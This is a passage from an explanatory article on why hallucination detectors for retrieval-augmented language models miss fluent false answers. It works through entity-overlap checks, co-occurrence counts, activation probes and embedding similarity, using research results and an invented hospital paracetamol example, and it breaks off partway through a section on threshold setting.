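# Why hallucination detectors miss fluent false answers: entity overlap, semantic similarity and stored knowledge

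## What a hallucination detector checks, and what counts as a miss

Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes write statements that are false or that go beyond the documents they were supposed to use. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a second program that labels an answer, or a single sentence or claim in it, as hallucinated or not. Many detectors work inside systems that look up documents before answering, because the detector can check the answer against those documents.

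### Answering from a passage

That arrangement is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a study of commercial legal research tools, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) describe its two steps. First, a search component picks a few relevant documents from a large collection, by matching keywords or comparing meaning numerically. The language model then receives the question and the retrieved text, called the passage, and writes an answer. Without retrieval, a model asked for the year of a court case has only its stored knowledge, meaning whatever training left in its weights, and for an obscure case it may produce a realistic but wrong year. With retrieval, it can read the year in the passage. Retrieval reduces errors but does not eliminate them. The LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools that the team tested each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of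 the time, although vendors had advertised the technique as a cure.

A hallucination detector checks an answer after the model generates it and before the reader sees it. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit that runs many detectors through one interface, represents the detector's input as a triple (c, q, a) of context, question and answer. The detector returns a score between 0 and 1, a label and, optionally, evidence such as the suspect words. The surrounding system can then serve the answer, retry or abstain. When the team added checks of this kind before and after generation in an assistant with long-term memory, accuracy on the answers it served rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, and the rate of answers unfaithful to the retrieved evidence fell from 20.2% to 9.8%, but the assistant abstained on 35.9% of questions. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, sells a simpler check that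 blocks any response below a minimum "grounding" score set by the customer.

### Four answers about paracetamol

Suppose that staff at an invented hospital put questions about paracetamol to such a system, and that the search returns this passage:

> In March 2026 Halden Hospital lowered its maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults from 4 g to 3 g. Dr Lindqvist proposed the change and Dr Reyes approved it.

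Four answers might come back.

- **Answer A:** The maximum daily dose for adults is 3 g.
- **Answer B:** Halden Hospital's maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults is 4 g.
- **Answer C:** Dr Reyes proposed the change and Dr Lindqvist approved it.
- **Answer D:** The maximum is 3 g, because higher doses can damage the liver.

Answer A restates the passage. Answer B is false, although every term in it occurs in the passage and 4 g is the commonly taught limit. Answer C names the right people but swaps their roles. This is a wrong-relation error, a false statement that connects real, correctly named entities in the wrong way. Answer D adds a medically true reason that the passage does not give.

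### Supported, true, both or neither

An answer is supported, also called faithful or grounded, if the passage states or implies it. An answer is factual if it is true, regardless of what the passage says. Answer A is both supported and factual, and answers B and C are neither. Answer D is factual but not fully supported.

In the remaining combination, the answer is supported but false because the retrieved passage is wrong or outdated. If Halden had lowered its limit again in June and the search had missed the new notice, answer A would match its source and still be wrong. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, a 2026 reprint of a New York Times article about the summaries Google places above its search results, describes a real case. Thomas Germain, a BBC podcast host, published a blog post that ranked him first in an invented hot-dog-eating championship for journalists.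 A day later, Google's summary repeated the ranking as fact. Because the summary matched its source, a detector that compares the two would have no basis for flagging it. Such a detector could flag another summary described in the article, which linked to a page listing the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member of a hall of fame but stated that there was no record of his induction.

True but unsupported answers are common. At the newspaper's request, the start-up Oumi ran the questions of a public factual benchmark through Google's search and used one AI model to grade correctness and another to grade support. In early 2026 about 91% of the summaries contained the correct answer, but only 39% were correct and also had every claim supported by the sources they cited. The correctness grade covered only the answer to the question asked, while the support grade covered every claim in the summary. Google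 objected that the benchmark contains errors and does not resemble real searches. Errors in the answer key would distort the 91%, but not Oumi's separate finding that the cited sources supported only 67% of individual claims. Unrepresentative questions could distort both figures.

### Which of these is a hallucination?

The word "hallucination" has no agreed definition, as *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) notes. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence, through summarization to its present loose sense of fluent text that is factually wrong. In the paper's example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when asked for his address, it replies that he is fictional and has none. A summarization researcher might call this reply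 a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher on general question answering might not, because it is true.

The stricter tradition counts anything the source does not support as a hallucination. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people mark every unsupported span, true or not, in one-sentence summaries of 500 news articles. They separated intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material from the document (as in answers B and C), from extrinsic ones, which add material from elsewhere (as in answer D). One summary correctly added the year 2016 to an election that the article had left undated. They call such a true addition a "factual hallucination". Over 90% of the extrinsic additions were erroneous, which is a fair reason to suspect additions, though those summarizers were far weaker than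 current models.

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a collection of nearly 18,000 hand-labelled answers from RAG systems, follows the same rule. A claim that a restaurant takes credit cards counts as a hallucination if the supplied text doesn't mention it, even if the restaurant does take them. Niu, Wu and colleagues chose this rule because models often get such details wrong, partly because stored knowledge goes out of date. They tag these cases separately so that others can redo the count. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives an example close to answer D. A passage lists the side effects of aspirin, and the answer adds, correctly, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks. The passage supports three of the answer's four claims, so its faithfulness score is 75%. The reader cannot check the fourth claim against the source, and the stored knowledge that produced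 it may be wrong next time.

Other studies define hallucination by whether what the answer says is true. Magesh and colleagues count a legal answer as hallucinated if it contains a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. They class a true claim with no citation as incomplete. They also apply a stricter standard to sources than most computer scientists do. In the preprint *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), an answer is "misgrounded" if it relies on a case from the wrong jurisdiction, even if it faithfully repeats the document the model was given. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), target a narrower category, "confabulations", which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that asking again may produce a different one.

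Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, formally define the two criteria. Reference faithfulness counts an answer as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference text does not support. Factual correctness counts it as hallucinated if it contains at least one claim that the reference contradicts, or one that is false and specific enough to check (a date, a name, a number). The criteria can disagree because a reference may fail to support a claim without contradicting it. Both accept a correct answer that adds nothing, and both reject a wrong answer or a correct one with a false detail attached. They disagree on a correct answer that adds a true detail missing from the reference, which reference faithfulness rejects and factual correctness accepts. The definitions also imply that an answer repeating an error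 in the reference passes the first criterion and fails the second.

Answers B and C are hallucinations under either rule, so a detector that lets them through has failed. Letting answer D through is a failure under the rule of *RAGTruth* but correct under factual correctness, so two studies can report different error rates for identical behaviour. Commercial products offer this choice in their settings. According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the stricter of two tiers lowers the score for anything the source does not state, including reasonable inferences, while the other allows reasoning and conversational phrasing. Valjakka and colleagues accept that a system meant to answer from its documents should usually be judged by whether those documents support its answers.

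### Why fluency gives no warning

Alansari and Luqman (2025) point out in their survey, *Large Language Models Hallucination*, that early language models, which chose each word from counts of short word sequences, often produced nonsense that anyone could spot. Current models write grammatical, relevant prose almost all the time. They produce true and false sentences by the same process of prediction, and a sentence only has to resemble well-formed text on its subject to be grammatical. Answers B and C are as well written as answer A.

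Some years ago, Maynez and colleagues showed that fluent text can be inaccurate, using five machine summaries of one article about the London mayoral race. All five are fluent and on topic, but several invent a candidate or give a real one the wrong office. *RAGTruth* contains a subtler error. A passage on ultrasound scans recommends weeks 20 to 32 of pregnancy for 3D imaging and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model's answer gives weeks 20 to 32 "for the best pictures". This reads like a helpful summary, and the error is noticeable only when the answer is compared with the passage.

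### The signals that detectors use

Fluency doesn't indicate whether an answer is true, so a detector has to use some other signal. Surveys and toolkits group detection methods differently, but sorting them by the signal they use gives five families.

Entity overlap is the share of names, dates and quantities in the answer that also occur in the passage; word-overlap scores include all words. Neither measures how the matched items relate to one another. Embedding similarity converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures how closely the lists align, but a false sentence about the right subject can still score well. Working detectors can combine these methods. *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses entity overlap, embedding similarity and a check on matching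 numbers.

An entailment model, also called a natural language inference (NLI) model, classifies whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. It comes closer to the definition of support, but can misjudge a claim whose evidence is subtle or scattered. An LLM judge is a language model instructed to decide whether the passage supports the answer, and its own stored knowledge can influence its verdict. The last family of detectors uses the probabilities the answering model gave to its words, the agreement among several of its answers to the same question, or patterns in its internal activity. These signals are less reliable when the model produces the same wrong answer every time with high probability.

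### Misses, false alarms and thresholds

A miss, or false negative, is a hallucination that the detector fails to flag. A false alarm, or false positive, is a sound answer that it flags.

| | Detector flags it | Detector lets it through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated answer | 15 | 5 (misses) | 20 |
| Sound answer | 8 (false alarms) | 72 | 80 |

Recall, sometimes called coverage, is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags: 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false-alarm rate is 8 of 80, or 10%. If the system withholds everything the detector flags, readers see 77 answers, of which 5 (about 6%) are hallucinated. That last figure also depends on how often the answering model errs, so the same detector used with a worse model would let more false answers through.

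Most detectors produce a risk score and label an answer as hallucinated if its score is above a threshold. A lower threshold might catch 18 of the 20 hallucinations in the table but also flag 24 of the 80 sound answers. The right threshold depends on the use. A hospital may accept many false alarms to avoid one wrong dose, while the operator of a shopping assistant probably would not.

Researchers use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to compare detectors without fixing a threshold. It equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen hallucination a higher risk score than a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound answers score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than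 guessing, and 1 is perfect. On the question-answering part of *RAGTruth*, Parchiev and colleagues measured 0.76 for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, acting as judge without special training, and 0.94 after training it on labelled examples.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss every error of one kind. For example, one hallucination in twenty might swap two people's roles, as answer C does. If the detector scores all of these as safer than every sound answer but ranks all other hallucinations correctly, its AUROC is still 0.95.

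## Entity overlap: the right names in a false statement

Language models often get names and numbers wrong, so checking them is a natural way to look for hallucinations. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization* (2019) reported that summarizers of that time erred mostly in entity names, numbers and pronouns, and less often in negation or common sense. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) saw a related pattern in newer language models, whose false statements contained numbers and dates especially often. An entity check needs no second language model and can point to the suspect word, but it misses a false statement when every name and number in it comes from the source passage.

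### The check, step by step

Such checks look for summaries that mention an entity missing from the source document, an error Xiao and Carenini (2022) describe in *Entity-based SpanCopy for Abstractive Summarization to Improve the Factual Consistency*. In one of their examples, a summary names Hampshire, which does not appear in the article. *Entity-driven Fact-aware Abstractive Summarization of Biomedical Literature* (2022) measures such errors by entity overlap, which it calls "precision-source". A detector can compute the overlap in four steps.

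1. Extract the names, dates and quantities from the answer, usually with named-entity recognition software, which labels spans of text as people, places, numbers and so on. Some detectors also extract noun phrases such as "daily dose".
2. Look for each item in the passage. A strict matcher requires the same string, while a looser one ignores capitals, plurals or word order.
3. Divide the number of items found by the number extracted.
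4. Flag the answer if the result is below a threshold, say 80%.

If E(a) is the set of items in the answer and E(c) the set in the passage, the score is

overlap = |E(a) ∩ E(c)| / |E(a)|.

Here is the result for the four answers about Halden Hospital, with noun phrases included.

| Answer | Items extracted | Found in passage | Overlap | Flagged at 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (supported) | maximum daily dose, adults, 3 g | 3 of 3 | 100% | No |
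| B (false) | Halden Hospital, maximum daily dose, paracetamol, adults, 4 g | 5 of 5 | 100% | No |
| C (false) | Dr Reyes, the change, Dr Lindqvist | 3 of 3 | 100% | No |
| D (true, partly unsupported) | maximum, 3 g, higher doses, liver | 2 of 4 | 50% | Yes |

The check flags only answer D, whose added reason is medically true, and passes both false answers, B and C. A detector that extracts only names and numbers would pass D as well, since "3 g" is the only such item in it. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because B and C already have the highest possible score and any threshold that caught them would flag every answer.

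Answer C contains exactly the same words as the second sentence of the passage, in a different order, so counting all the words instead of the entities doesn't help either. Any score that ignores word order will treat the two as identical.

The check does catch names and numbers that aren't in the passage. The overlap would drop if an answer named a Dr Holm as the person who approved the change, or gave the limit as 5 g. It would also drop if a correct answer gave the limit as 3,000 mg, unless the matcher converted units.

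### What makes a relation wrong

Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026) formally distinguish entity errors from relation errors in *Halluverse-M^3*. They represent a statement as ⟨r; e₁, …, eₖ; a⟩, where r is the relation, the e's are the entities it connects, and a is the set of attributes, such as dates and quantities. An entity error keeps the relation and the attributes but replaces at least one entity. A relation error keeps the entities and changes the relation, an attribute or both.

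Answer B is a relation error by this definition, because it keeps the hospital and changes the quantity. Answer C is harder to classify. "Dr Reyes proposed the change" has the wrong person compared with "Dr Lindqvist proposed the change", and the wrong verb compared with "Dr Reyes approved it". Under either label, an entity check catches a substituted name or number from outside the passage but misses one taken from elsewhere in it. Qiu and colleagues call one common form of these missed substitutions "misattribution", in which a fact about one entity is attributed to another. A passage that mentions several people, dates or doses gives many opportunities for this error.

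Wrong relations are also harder to identify than wrong entities for language models that read the full text. Abdaljalil and colleagues had GPT-4o insert one error into each of several correct answers and summaries, had native speakers validate the results, and then asked 14 models to name the type of error. On English question answering, GPT-4o correctly identified 96.1% of entity errors and 86.7% of relation errors. All 14 models scored lower on relation errors, by 9 to 12 percentage points. The task was easier than real detection in one respect, since the models saw the correct text next to the altered text and knew that an error was present. GPT-4o's role in inserting the errors may also have helped it recognize them.

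A detector could compare whole relations instead of entities. Katwe, Balabantaray and colleagues (2026) describe such a method in *A Grounded and Decomposed Framework for Relation-Level Hallucination Evaluation in Abstractive Summarization*. It extracts subject–verb–object triples from a summary and looks for the same triples in the source and in a human-written summary. It would catch answer C, because the triple (Reyes, propose, change) is not in the Halden passage. It would probably miss answer B, because it reduces each subject and object to a single head word and discards numerals, so "3 g" and "4 g" both become "g".

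Katwe and colleagues tested their index on 800 news articles and found that it distinguishes between summarization systems. For example, on one group of articles it ranks the summarizer BART above PEGASUS, while an entity-based index ranks PEGASUS higher. They did not compare the index with human labels of individual errors, so its miss rate is unknown.

### QuCo-RAG: do the two names ever occur together?

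Min, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *QuCo-RAG*, counted how many hallucinations a check on pairs of entities misses and how many of those misses involve a wrong relation. Their system decides when a model should pause and look something up. After each sentence, a small extraction model produces triples of head entity, relation and tail entity, such as (Beowulf & Grendel, directed by, Sturla Gunnarsson). The system then counts the stretches of text in a large corpus that contain both entities. With h for the head, t for the tail and P for the corpus, the count is

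cooc(h, t; P) = the number of windows in P that contain both h and t.

Each window is 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long. If any triple in the sentence has a count of zero, the system retrieves documents and has the model write the sentence again.

The corpus is the training data of the OLMo-2 models, about 4 trillion tokens of text. QuCo-RAG does not search the retrieved passage at this step, so a count of zero suggests that the model had no basis in training for connecting the two entities, but doesn't show whether the passage supports the connection. No corpus compiled before March 2026 could contain Halden's notice, so the true statement that Dr Reyes approved the new limit and the false statement that Dr Lindqvist approved it would both get a count of zero. Min and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, noting that a corpus from 2024 cannot verify sports results from 2025.

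The count deliberately leaves out the relation because the same relation can be worded in many ways, such as "employed by" and "worked at", while names vary less. Min and colleagues point out that a count of zero is a strong warning, but a positive count does not show that the statement is right, because the two entities may occur together for some other reason. Answer C passes a passage check because of the same weakness.

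To measure the effect, they took OLMo-2-7B's incorrect answers to 200 questions from each of two datasets, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions require facts from more than one article. GPT-5.2-Thinking marked the hallucinated sentences in the answers, and they checked which of these the co-occurrence count had flagged.

| | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated sentences | 183 | 202 |
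| Flagged by the co-occurrence count | 95 (51.9%) | 95 (47.0%) |
| Missed | 88 (48.1%) | 107 (53.0%) |
| Misses that involve a wrong relation | 60 (68.2% of misses) | 63 (58.9% of misses) |
| Flagged after adding a relation check | 149 (81.4%) | 156 (77.2%) |

So the count missed about half of the hallucinated sentences. Most of the misses, nearly a third of all the hallucinated sentences in each sample, were wrong-relation errors. The count could not have caught these because the two entities do occur together in the corpus, even though the stated relation between them is false.

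The percentages come from questions that one fairly small model got wrong, and a single LLM supplied the labels. Min and colleagues present the analysis as a way to find the main cause of misses, not as an estimate of the system's overall accuracy. The analysis also doesn't apply directly to checks against a retrieved passage. A passage is far smaller than a training corpus, so checking against it will catch many pairs of names that happen to occur together somewhere on the web. But a passage about the right subject tends to contain the names that an answer might mix up.

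Counting joint occurrences more strictly gave modest gains. Requiring the two entities to occur within 50 tokens of each other, instead of 1,000, raised the share of exactly correct answers on 2WikiMultihopQA from 31.5% to 32.8%. In a separate run, requiring 20 joint occurrences instead of one raised the share from 32.7% to 34.3% and increased retrievals by about a quarter. Two names can appear together often and close to each other even when the relation a sentence asserts between them is false.

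### Adding the relation back

Min and colleagues also tested a relation check, shown in the last row of the table. If the two entities occur together, the system also searches the corpus for the head, relation and tail as one continuous phrase. If it finds no such phrase, it retrieves documents and has the sentence rewritten. Adding the check raised detection to 81.4% on HotpotQA and 77.2% on 2WikiMultihopQA. The share of exactly correct answers rose by 2.4 and 2.1 percentage points.

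Retrievals per question also rose, by 39% on HotpotQA (from 2.70 to 3.74) and by 51% on 2WikiMultihopQA (from 2.43 to 3.68), so the team left the relation check optional.

An exact phrase search would probably also flag true statements in unusual wording, for the same reason Min and colleagues gave for leaving out the relation. The corpus might contain "Sturla Gunnarsson made Beowulf & Grendel" but not "Beowulf & Grendel directed by Sturla Gunnarsson", so the search would return zero for a true claim. Even the simpler count has this problem with names. Min and colleagues acknowledge that a sentence about "NYC" may trigger an unnecessary retrieval if the corpus connects the same facts with "New York City".

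The paper does not report how often either check flags a correct sentence. The table covers only hallucinated sentences, so a system that flagged everything would score 100% on it. Some of the additional retrievals probably followed correct sentences, but the published totals don't separate these from the useful ones. The final answers improved, so the extra retrievals did more good than harm overall.

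Min and colleagues argue that false alarms matter little in their system because each one causes only an unnecessary search and a short delay. That is reasonable for a system that looks things up and tries again. But if a hospital's assistant withheld every flagged answer, each false alarm would deprive someone of a correct answer. Someone would need to measure the relation check's false-alarm rate before recommending it for that use.

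### Probes for invented entities

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) look for false names, dates and citations without checking them against any text. They use probes, small classifiers that run on a model's internal activations while it writes. For each token, the probe takes a weighted sum of the activations in a late layer and converts it into a probability that the token belongs to a hallucinated entity. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens. The method is fast enough to flag a name as it appears.

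Training such a probe requires many labelled entities. The team had models write long, detailed answers, and Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported or not. The simplest probes leave the answering model unchanged. A stronger version also trains LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the model's layers.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, the stronger probe reached an AUROC of 0.90, compared with 0.71 for a method based on disagreement among repeated answers. With the threshold set for a 10% false-alarm rate, it flagged 72% of the hallucinated entities, and 68% for the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Obeso and colleagues consider this insufficient for practical use. When they made a model abstain if a probe's score was too high, reducing hallucinations meaningfully also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

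They also tested the labelling process by paraphrasing Wikipedia passages, inserting known errors and running Claude's labelling on 100 of the results. It found 729 of 904 errors, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. These figures describe the labels, not the probes, but errors in the labels affect both how well a probe can learn and how accurately anyone can measure its performance.

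Obeso and colleagues point out that entity-based methods leave out errors that assert a false relation between real entities. Many factual errors are of this kind, and they contain no single hallucinated entity to detect. In answer C, for instance, both doctors exist and both were involved in the change, so an annotator would have no clear entity to mark as hallucinated.

The boundary is less strict in practice, because Claude sometimes marked a whole phrase when it could not attribute an error to one entity, and the probes learned to do the same. In a legal answer, they flagged the invented detail that a search took place "at his residence in San Diego". They also detected wrong answers to mathematics problems well, with an AUROC of 0.88 on Llama-3.3-70B, although these answers contain no entities of this kind. The probes may therefore catch some wrong-relation errors, but the study does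 not measure how many. They also do not specifically target contradictions of a supplied passage, so they were not built to catch answer B, which repeats a widely taught limit.

### Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification

Jia and colleagues try to make the comparison with the retrieved passage more demanding. Their method extracts named entities, numbers and noun phrases from the answer. For each mention s, it selects the most relevant stretch of the passage, e, and computes three scores.

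- The identity score is 1 if either text contains the other. Otherwise it measures how many tokens they share.
- The semantic score is the similarity between the embeddings of the two texts.
- The numerical score compares N(s), the set of numbers in the mention, with N(e), the set of numbers in the evidence: |N(s) ∩ N(e)| / |N(s) ∪ N(e)|.

The numerical score is the one that should separate answer A from answer B. The relevant evidence for both is the first sentence of the passage, which contains the numbers 2026, 4 and 3. "3 g" and "4 g" each have one number in common with the evidence, out of three in total, so both score 1/3. If the evidence were only the words "from 4 g to 3 g", both would score 1/2.

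The formula works when the evidence contains a single number. If the passage had said only that the limit is 3 g, "3 g" would have scored 1 and "4 g" would have scored 0. The formula can fail when the evidence gives several values, as announcements of a change usually do.

The method then combines the scores with weights that depend on the type of mention. For numbers, the default weights are 0.25 for identity, 0.25 for semantic similarity and 0.50 for numerical agreement. Both doses occur word for word in the evidence and so have an identity score of 1. The support for each is therefore

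0.25 × 1 + 0.25 × (semantic score) + 0.50 × 1/3 ≈ 0.42 + 0.25 × (semantic score),

plus the same bonus for both if the evidence contains key terms from the question. Only the semantic score can differ, and nothing in it ensures that the current limit scores higher than the old one.

### Would the later stages catch the wrong dose?

Jia and colleagues add a test meant to expose accidental matches. They recompute the support after removing the strongest piece of evidence, after removing punctuation and capitals, after compressing spaces, and after deleting everything except letters and digits. They treat support as fragile if it drops sharply under these changes.

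The three changes in formatting would not affect answer B, because "4" remains in the passage. Removing the strongest evidence would delete the only sentence that mentions a dose, so "3 g" and "4 g" would lose support equally. In a larger collection, the test could even favour the wrong answer. If the search also returned several old notices giving the limit as 4 g, that figure would keep its support after the removal, while 3 g would lose the only notice that mentions it. None of the four changes tests whether the evidence connects a number to the right claim.

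Two other parts of the method might still catch answer B. One is a set of patterns for explicit contradictions, including mismatched times, conflicting numbers and inconsistent relations. When a pattern matches, the method by default subtracts 1 from the support, which cancels even a perfect score. A pattern that recognized "lowered from 4 g to 3 g" as replacing one value with another could therefore flag the old dose. Jia and colleagues describe these patterns as lightweight but do not list them, so it is unclear whether they cover this case.

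The other is a fine-tuned language model, which Jia and colleagues call the verifier. It receives the question, the retrieved passages and the answer, and copies out the answer with tags around the unsupported entities. All of the main results come from this model. Since it reads complete sentences, it could in principle detect that the hospital had abandoned the 4 g limit or that the two doctors had swapped roles. However, its training tags come from the support scores and contradiction patterns. If these treat "4 g" as supported, the verifier will learn to leave such errors untagged, and it would have to rely on the reading ability it had before fine-tuning to catch them.

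### What the published results cover

Jia and colleagues compared their method with 11 others on RAGTruth, HotpotQA and DelucionQA, a dataset of questions about car manuals. The table gives AUROC for their method and for TSV, the strongest competitor on average. TSV uses the model's internal representations to separate true answers from false ones.

| Underlying model | Method | *RAGTruth* | HotpotQA | DelucionQA | Average |
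|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Entity verification | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| | TSV | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA2-7B | Entity verification | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| | TSV | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| LLaMA2-13B | Entity verification | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| | TSV | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 |

Entity verification has a higher average than TSV with all three models, by two to three points out of 100, and scores slightly lower in only one of the nine comparisons. These models are old, but the method also beat three strong competitors on *RAGTruth* with the newer Qwen3-8B. These scores are for whole answers, and AUROC was only 0.77 to 0.78 when the task was to identify individual unsupported entities on *RAGTruth*.

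With LLaMA2-13B, the method's average AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.82 without the perturbation test and to 0.84 without the numerical comparison. Both parts evidently help on these datasets, even though the perturbation test would not separate the two doses in the Halden example.

For Qwen3-8B, Jia and colleagues also report a recall of 81.6%, but this may not mean that the method misses 18.4% of hallucinated answers. The F1 score, normally a kind of average of precision and recall, is 75.4%, which is lower than both and so impossible if all three figures describe the hallucinated answers alone. The figures may be averages over hallucinated and sound answers, in which case the miss rate could be higher or lower than 18.4%.

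The appendix separates the results by dataset, underlying model, component and text-window length, but none of the results are broken down by type of error, such as whether an answer invents a name or wrongly connects two real ones. The high AUROC values therefore don't show how well the method detects wrong-relation errors.

The closest evidence is a single worked example. The question is whether Masherbrum or Khunyang Chhish is the taller mountain, and the retrieved text gives their heights as 7,821 m and 7,823 m. The model answers that Masherbrum is taller, then correctly states both heights. Every name and number in this answer occurs in the passage, so a plain overlap check would pass it. The fine-tuned verifier flags it, so the method can catch at least some errors of this kind, but this one is relatively easy because the answer contradicts itself. The verifier also tags "Masherbrum"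 and "7821 m", although the passage gives that height for that mountain and the mistake is in the word "taller", which isn't an entity.

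## Embedding similarity: false answers that stay close to the source

Unlike an overlap check, which breaks an answer into separate items, an embedding check compares whole texts. It can therefore match sentences that mean much the same in different words, such as "adults may take no more than three grams a day" and "the maximum daily dose for adults is 3 g". It is also fast and takes little compute. But the comparison depends mostly on topic and wording, which a false answer can share with the passage.

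### From sentences to vectors

Embeddings, also called vectors, come from a neural network called a sentence encoder. The small encoder all-MiniLM-L6-v2 produces 384 numbers for each text, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large produces 3,072. Software usually compares two vectors u and v by the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator divides by the vectors' lengths, so only their directions count. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at a right angle. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, an angle of about 16 degrees.

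The simplest detector embeds the answer and the passage and flags the answer if their cosine similarity is below a threshold. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, looked up the default thresholds in widely used libraries. An evaluator in LlamaIndex, a toolkit for building RAG systems, accepts an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with a reference answer is at least 0.8. On Frias's test pairs, this evaluator accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, depending on the encoder.

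### Why one changed word barely moves the vector

Embedding similarity misses these errors partly because of how encoders learn. Developers train them on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer, moving each pair's vectors closer and pushing those of unrelated texts apart. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, points out that this training rewards shared vocabulary, topic and sentence form, whether or not a text is true. "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both plausible replies to a question about Australia's capital, so Marín expects an encoder to place them about equally far from the question.

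The other reason is that a small edit can reverse a sentence's meaning, while a faithful paraphrase may replace nearly every word. For example, the true sentence "Halden Hospital's maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults is 3 g" differs from Answer B by one digit, so the two share 11 of the 13 distinct words they contain between them. The equally true "Adults there may take no more than three grams a day" shares only one of 22 with the original sentence. In Frias's test material, reversed instructions shared about 72% of their words with the original, and faithful rewrites shared about 6%.

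An encoder that responds strongly to wording will therefore rate many reversals as closer to the original than many paraphrases. Frias found this in a working product meant to flag rewritten instructions whose meaning had changed. It missed all 56 changes in meaning, including one that turned "Withhold the study drug" into "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, where the two versions had a cosine of 0.96. All 56 scored above 0.83, and the product flagged only scores below 0.60. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.87 and 0.99. Changed quantities were among the worst cases, with AUROCs of 0.16 and 0.07 on two sets of examples, so the altered instruction nearly always scored as more similar to the original than a faithful rewrite did.

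Answer B depends on a number, and *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tests how well encoders represent numbers. It uses 1,000 financial questions, each with two answers that differ only in a number. For the question "Who owns over 15% of the company?", one answer gives an investor a 20% stake and the other a 5% stake. Across 13 encoders and 18 number formats, the correct answer had the higher cosine with the question 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Encoders built from large language models did better than older designs, and the best result was 74%, for decimals such as 0.8. This test is harder than noticing that 3 differs from 4, because the encoder has to represent which number is larger. For answer B, even an encoder that recorded every number exactly would also have to record which dose is current, because the Halden passage contains both doses.

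Answer C swaps two roles, and encoders do better here. In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) automatically altered sentences and tested whether 29 encoders would rate the altered version at least as similar to the original as a true paraphrase. For "The snake bites the tiger", the paraphrase is "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" and the altered version is "The tiger bites the snake". The encoders made this mistake in 21% of cases with swapped roles, 29% with negations and 31% with antonyms. Encoders take word order into account, so unlike a word count, they do not treat answer C as identical to the sentence it distorts.

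Ranking two sentences correctly is easier than detecting a false one, though. A detector in use has one answer and no paraphrase to rank it against, so it must compare the answer's cosine similarity with a fixed threshold. In Frias's tests, when reversals and paraphrases shared equally many words with the original, the two strongest encoders separated them with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so their vectors do contain information about the reversal. But the best threshold for texts with similar wording typically differed by about 0.26 from the best threshold for texts with different wording. A formula that adjusted for shared words reached 75% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) on one set of rewritten instructions, but only 53% on a second set from a separate authoring session. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten pairs and there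 was one annotator.

### Setting the threshold to catch 95% of hallucinations

In *The Semantic Illusion*, Sinha (2025) asked how many sound answers such a detector must flag to catch nearly all hallucinations. The detector averages three risk scores.

- Embedding distance is 1 − max cos(answer, document), where the maximum runs over the retrieved documents. An answer close to any one document scores low.
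- The entailment score uses an NLI model to estimate how well the documents support the answer's least supported sentence.
- The token score is the share of content words in the answer that have no similar word in the documents.

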